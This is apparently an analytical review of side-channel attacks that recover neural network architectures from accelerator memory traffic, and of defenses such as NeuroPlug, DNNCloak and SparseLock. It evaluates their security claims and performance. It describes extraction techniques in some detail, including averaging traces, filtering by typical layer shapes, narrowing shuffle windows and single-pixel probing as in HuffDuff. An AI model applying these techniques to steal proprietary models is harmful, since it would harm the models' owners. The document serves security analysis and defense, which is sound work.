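Finding $X$ exactly by averaging alone could take a very long time. With a standard deviation of 5,000, an attacker would need 100 million runs to bring the typical error down to half a value. An attacker who knows how people design networks can skip most of those runs.

The size of a square feature map is a multiple of its width squared, so Shrivastava and Sarangi consider only numbers divisible by a square larger than 1. This filter is weak by itself because about 39% of whole numbers pass it, including every multiple of 4.

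It helps the attacker far more to assume that the width is 14, 28, 56, 112 or 224 and the number of channels is a multiple of 16. Every possible size is then a multiple of 3,136, so the attacker can identify the size if the error is below 1,568, which takes 41 runs for about 95% confidence. Some shapes still have the same size, such as 112×112 with 64 channels and 56×56 with 256, so the attacker would also need the weight counts to tell them apart.

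### What the attacks broke

Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke six defenses. Five appear in earlier sections, and the sixth is SEALing (2021), which encrypts only a network's most important weights.

| Defense | Type of attack they list | What the attack uses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling by Liu and colleagues | Statistical | Writes that nothing reads |
| NeurObfuscator | Statistical | Mean of the noise |
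| ObfuNAS | Statistical | Mean of the noise |
| DNNCloak | Outside knowledge, leaked constant | Unchanged values, buffer size |
| NPUFort | Outside knowledge | Access pattern |
| SEALing | Outside knowledge | Access pattern |

NPUFort and SEALing do little to hide the access pattern, so the original address-counting attack should already work on them. The attack on the shuffling defense filters out writes that are never read and does not depend on averaging. The paper lists the mean of the noise as the weakness only for NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, and neither adds noise that changes from run to run.

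The attacks took at most 60,000 runs. The paper's introduction gives an estimate of 8 to 10 hours for these runs if fabricated 7-nanometer chips were available, while the conclusion gives the same time for "current machines." The introduction is probably more accurate, because the experiments simulated the accelerator and its memory and didn't attack a physical chip. Ten hours for 60,000 runs is 0.6 seconds per run, which is slow for an accelerator classifying one small image, so the estimate may include time for recording and analysis.

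The paper describes a weakness in each defense but does not report which layer sizes the attacks recovered or how many candidates were left, so it is hard to judge how completely the attacks broke each defense.

### Networks rewritten only once

NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS change the network before it runs, so every run contains the same changes. If the defender widens a 112×112 feature map from 64 to 80 channels, the map grows from 802,816 to 1,003,520 values. After 60,000 runs, the attacker will be sure of the larger number, because the chip processes a map of that size every time. Averaging removes measurement errors from the trace of the rewritten network, but the attacker still has to work out the original network.

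A leaked constant does not help an attacker here either. The owner's search chose the extra 200,704 values for one layer of one network, so they are not built into the chip, and someone at the chip company would not know the number. An employee of the network's owner might know it, but could leak the original structure just as easily.

The choice of rewrites is therefore more like a key than a design constant, but it is a poor key because an attacker may be able to infer it from the finished network with simplification rules or a trained translator. Knowing common layer shapes also helps the attacker. If a network's other layers all have 64, 128 or 256 channels, a layer with 80 looks suspicious, and 64 is the obvious guess for its original width. Widening it to 128 would look more natural but would double the feature map.

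Shrivastava and Sarangi say that splitting and fusing layers enlarges the attacker's search only "moderately" because it does not fundamentally change the traffic, timing or access counts. This is fair for splitting by output channels, since the pieces' outputs add up to the original map. It is less convincing for widening, which permanently changes the map's size.

They give no count for the larger search. In Che and Wang's count for AlexNet, splitting enlarged the search enormously, but only for an attacker who cannot tell real layer boundaries from false ones. The protection from splitting therefore depends on how well an attacker can regroup the pieces, which neither paper tests.

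### When new randomness helps the attacker

Averaging and similar methods are more dangerous for defenses that make new random choices in every run. The shuffling defense of Liu and colleagues hides each layer boundary at a random position inside a window of $W$ cycles. Suppose the chip chooses a new position each time. Every window contains the boundary, so the boundary must lie where all the windows overlap. After $n$ runs, the average width of that overlap is

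$$\frac{2W}{n+1}.$$

A 512-cycle window shrinks to about 10 cycles after 100 runs and to 1 cycle after 1,023. If the owner instead fixes the window's position once, an attacker learns nothing more about the boundary from repeated runs. Liu and colleagues tested their defense against an attacker with a single trace and do not say how often the chip should choose a new position.

DNNCloak has a similar problem. It keeps a random share of each feature map on the chip, up to the size of a small buffer. Che and Wang made the share random because an attacker could easily work out a constant one. If the chip chooses a new share in every run, though, it will have kept almost nothing in the run with the most traffic. With a 32-kilobyte buffer and all shares equally likely, the highest traffic in 1,000 runs would be only about 33 bytes below the true size. The attacker could also work out the buffer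 size from the difference between the highest and lowest traffic, without needing a leak. The attacker would still have to sort the false layers from the real ones.

### How NeuroPlug multiplies the traffic

NeuroPlug changes what the attacker observes to

$$Y = CX + N,$$

where $C$ is between 0 and 1 and comes from compressing the data. How well a feature map compresses depends on the numbers in it, so $C$ differs between layers and images. The chip's designers do not know it in advance and cannot leak it.

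The noise has a constant part $\alpha$ and a part that varies between runs. The owner stores $\alpha$ and the settings for the varying part in the encrypted model, so both count as part of the key. Shrivastava and Sarangi assume that the attacker can remove the varying part, which leaves $CX + \alpha$.

The chip cuts a feature map into small blocks called tiles and goes through them in a fixed order: all the channels at one position, then the next position along the row, then the next row. This turns the three-dimensional map into a one-dimensional sequence, which the paper calls a space-filling curve. In the simplest case, the chip writes each map once and reads it once in the same order, so the number of repeated reads no longer reveals the number of output channels.

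The chip then compresses the tiles and packs them into 60-kilobyte bins, leaving some space empty as noise. A tile can continue from one bin into the next. The chip always reads or writes a whole bin and takes the same time to process each one, so an observer sees only a series of identical transfers.

If neither the map nor the weights fit on the chip, the chip has to read the weights again for each part of the map, and the number of repeats would reveal the map's size. The owner can hide the repeats by storing a separate copy of the weights for each pass, one after another, so that each pass uses new addresses. A layer with 9.4 megabytes of weights would take up about 38 megabytes if the chip needed four passes.

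Skip connections remain visible because the chip has to reread an earlier map. Shrivastava and Sarangi acknowledge this but expect the attacker to struggle to identify which layer the map came from.

The 112×112 map with 64 channels, which occupies 3.2 megabytes, illustrates the effect of $C$. If it compresses by a factor of 2.5, it fills 22 bins, or 1.32 megabytes. The paper assumes that the attacker expects a factor between 1.5 and 40, so the original map could be anywhere from 2 to 53 megabytes. Without compression, rounding up to whole bins and adding up to 8,000 bytes of noise would leave an uncertainty of less than 70 kilobytes.

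### Where the 10⁷⁰ comes from

Shrivastava and Sarangi measure security by how many guesses an attacker would need. For each layer, the attacker calculates how probable each size is and tries the most probable first. The true size's position in that order is its rank. Multiplying the ranks of all the layers gives the maximum number of combinations the attacker has to try, so three layers with ranks of 10, 20 and 5 would require up to 1,000.

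To find the probabilities, the attacker solves for the size:

$$X = (Y - \alpha) \times \frac{1}{C}.$$

This is a product of two unknowns. The paper calculates its distribution with the Mellin transform, which for a probability density $f$ is

$$g(s) = \int_0^\infty x^{s-1} f(x)\,dx.$$

This transform is the average of $X^{s-1}$. If $X$ is the product of two independent unknowns, its transform equals the product of theirs. The attacker can therefore multiply the two transforms and convert the result back into a distribution for $X$.

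At the same noise level, the search space for VGG-16 was about 10⁷⁰ with compression and 10²⁶ without it. Compression therefore enlarged it by a factor of about 10⁴⁴, although the paper's introduction gives the factor as 10⁷⁰.

Spread evenly over VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, 10⁷⁰ combinations works out to about 240,000 guesses per layer. The total is so large because the paper assumes that an attacker cannot check layers separately and must train a whole network to test each combination. If the attacker could check one layer at a time, searching all 13 would take only about 3 million guesses.

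The estimate also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The paper's filter for common sizes is the weak one that 39% of whole numbers pass, which removes only about five of the orders of magnitude over 13 layers. A better-informed attacker might assume a network in the style of VGG, with 13 layers of 3×3 kernels. Suppose the map widths come from six standard values and never increase, and the channel counts are powers of two from 16 to 512 and never decrease. The number of such networks is

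$$\binom{18}{5}^2 = 8{,}568^2 \approx 73 \text{ million},$$

and VGG-16 is one of them. That is still too many to train, but the attacker has not yet looked at the trace. An unusual network would be much harder to find this way.

Other figures suggest that the size of the search depends heavily on how it is counted. For ResNet-18, NeuroPlug's search is 10¹⁹⁶, or about 2 billion guesses for each of the 21 layers with weights, including those on skip connections, although the network's largest feature map has only 802,816 values. *SparseLock* puts the search at 5.2 × 10⁹⁸ for VGG-16 and 5.1 × 10⁹⁶ for ResNet-18, so by its count ResNet-18 has the slightly smaller search. I would not read any of these numbers as a measure of security comparable to the length of an encryption key.

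### Whether known inputs reveal the compression

An attacker who chooses the input image can compress it with the same method and calculate $C$ for the first layer. To prevent this, Shrivastava and Sarangi have the chip mix dummy data into the first layer before compressing it. They argue that $C$ is hard to estimate in later layers because an attacker who does not know the weights cannot predict the values in the feature maps.

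The attacker doesn't need to predict those numbers exactly, though. $C$ cannot exceed 1, so $Y - \alpha$ is a lower limit on $X$. The attacker can raise that limit by trying many images and keeping the one that causes the most traffic. Running the same images through public networks would show how well such maps usually compress.

The expected range of 1.5 to 40 is probably too wide for such an attacker, because compression reduced total memory traffic by a factor of only 2.52 on average in the paper's simulation. If the factor for the example map were known to lie between 2 and 3, the original size of the 1.32-megabyte map would be 2.6 to 4 megabytes. Among sizes that differ by factors of two, only 3.2 megabytes fits. This would not work for every layer, because the average also covers weights and individual layers may vary much more. The owner can also change $C$ by adding random data to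 a layer, which slows the network somewhat.

Changing the image would not help the attacker with the weights, because they compress by the same factor in every run. The attacker would need another way to estimate that factor.

#### HuffDuff

Compression can leak information, as Yang, Nair and Lis showed in 2023 with an attack called HuffDuff. They used images that were black except for one bright pixel. A 3×3 kernel spreads a pixel in the middle of the image over nine output positions, but a pixel in the corner over only four. A chip that does not store or send zeros therefore produces more traffic for the middle pixel. An attacker can find the kernel's width by moving the pixel inward from the edge until the traffic stops rising. According to *SparseLock*, the attack left only 40 to 70 candidates for VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

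Fixed-size bins are a good defense against this. In a layer with 64 output channels and no biases, the pixel produces at most 576 nonzero values when it is in the middle and 256 when it is in the corner. Both take up less than 3 kilobytes, so either fits in one bin and the attacker sees the same transfer.

### How well NeuroPlug did in tests

Shrivastava and Sarangi tested NeuroPlug against HuffDuff with 2,048 simulated traces, the number the original attack used. Against other defenses, they allowed 60,000 runs, about 30 times as many, which would make random errors about five times smaller. The test therefore does not show how NeuroPlug would do against an attacker with 60,000 runs.

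They also tested DNNCloak and NeuroPlug for leakage the same way they tested NeurObfuscator. Mutual information captures any statistical relationship, while correlation captures only linear ones. The table combines their memory-traffic results with the figures for *SparseLock* from its own paper.

| Defense | Correlation | Mutual information | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.959 | 0.898 | 0.658 |
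| DNNCloak | 0.923 | 0.846 | 0.038 |
| SparseLock | 0.566 | 0.749 | 0.031 |
| NeuroPlug | 0.243 | 0.436 | 0.057 |
| Random data | 0.211 | 0.234 | 0.123 |

NeuroPlug's correlation is close to that of random data, but its mutual information is almost twice as high, which suggests that the traffic still leaks some information.

The Fisher information is less useful here. It should measure how much an observation reveals about a hidden quantity, yet random data scores higher than three of the defenses. *SparseLock* calculates it by adding up the differences between the probabilities of neighboring values, so the result depends on how uneven the distribution is and does not directly measure how the traffic relates to layer size.

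The researchers also trained the attacker's nine best guesses on CIFAR-10. These networks reached only 10 to 20% accuracy, about the same as a randomly generated network, which shows that the guesses were poor. An attacker who simply used a standard VGG-16 would do far better, since the one in the paper reached about 90% after pruning.

*SparseLock* uses similar bins without the secret noise, and argues that working out what the bins contain is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But some cases can still be easy, and an attacker who wants a layer's size needs only the total amount of data.

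### Speed and chip area

NeuroPlug was about 15% faster than DNNCloak in the simulation, and Shrivastava and Sarangi attribute this to compression. An undefended chip could also use compression, which on its own made the chip 2.52 times as fast as the unprotected baseline in their test. They describe NeuroPlug as slightly slower than that baseline, so an undefended chip with compression would be roughly two and a half times as fast as NeuroPlug.

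The earlier design, *SparseLock*, lost less speed. It ran 1.7 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 2.5 times for compression alone, so hiding the traffic increased running time by about 47%. Its speed advantage over DNNCloak was also about 47%, roughly three times NeuroPlug's. The two papers used somewhat different sets of networks, but NeuroPlug's extra noise may account for part of the difference.

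NeuroPlug's added circuits would take up 1.58 square millimeters in a 28-nanometer process and use 130 milliwatts. The accelerator they would protect measures 5.5 square millimeters, so the defense would make it about 29% larger. Shrivastava and Sarangi call this "quite modest," which may be true for an expensive chip but less so for a cheap one. These figures come from a complete circuit design, not a manufactured chip. Shrivastava and Sarangi say the method also works for transformers but give no results for them.

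### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of NeuroPlug or repeated the attacks on the six earlier defenses.

*Double Strike* (2026) reports a way around defenses that skip part of a network's arithmetic to stop attackers from recovering weights from physical measurements such as power use. One of these defenses, MACPruning (2025), varies which operations it skips so that an attacker cannot easily combine recordings. An attacker can defeat this by processing the recordings before combining them. The result does not transfer directly to memory traces, but it is another reason to test randomized defenses against attackers who know how the randomness works.

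CloakLM, the 2026 defense for language models by Jain and colleagues, still uses additive noise. It sends harmless reads and writes over the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer. An attacker who only wanted to know the volume of real traffic could probably average much of this out. But the extra traffic also slows down anyone copying the weights over the same connection, and averaging would not recover that bandwidth. Jain and colleagues report that the extra traffic does not measurably slow the model itself, because inference uses little of the connection's capacity.
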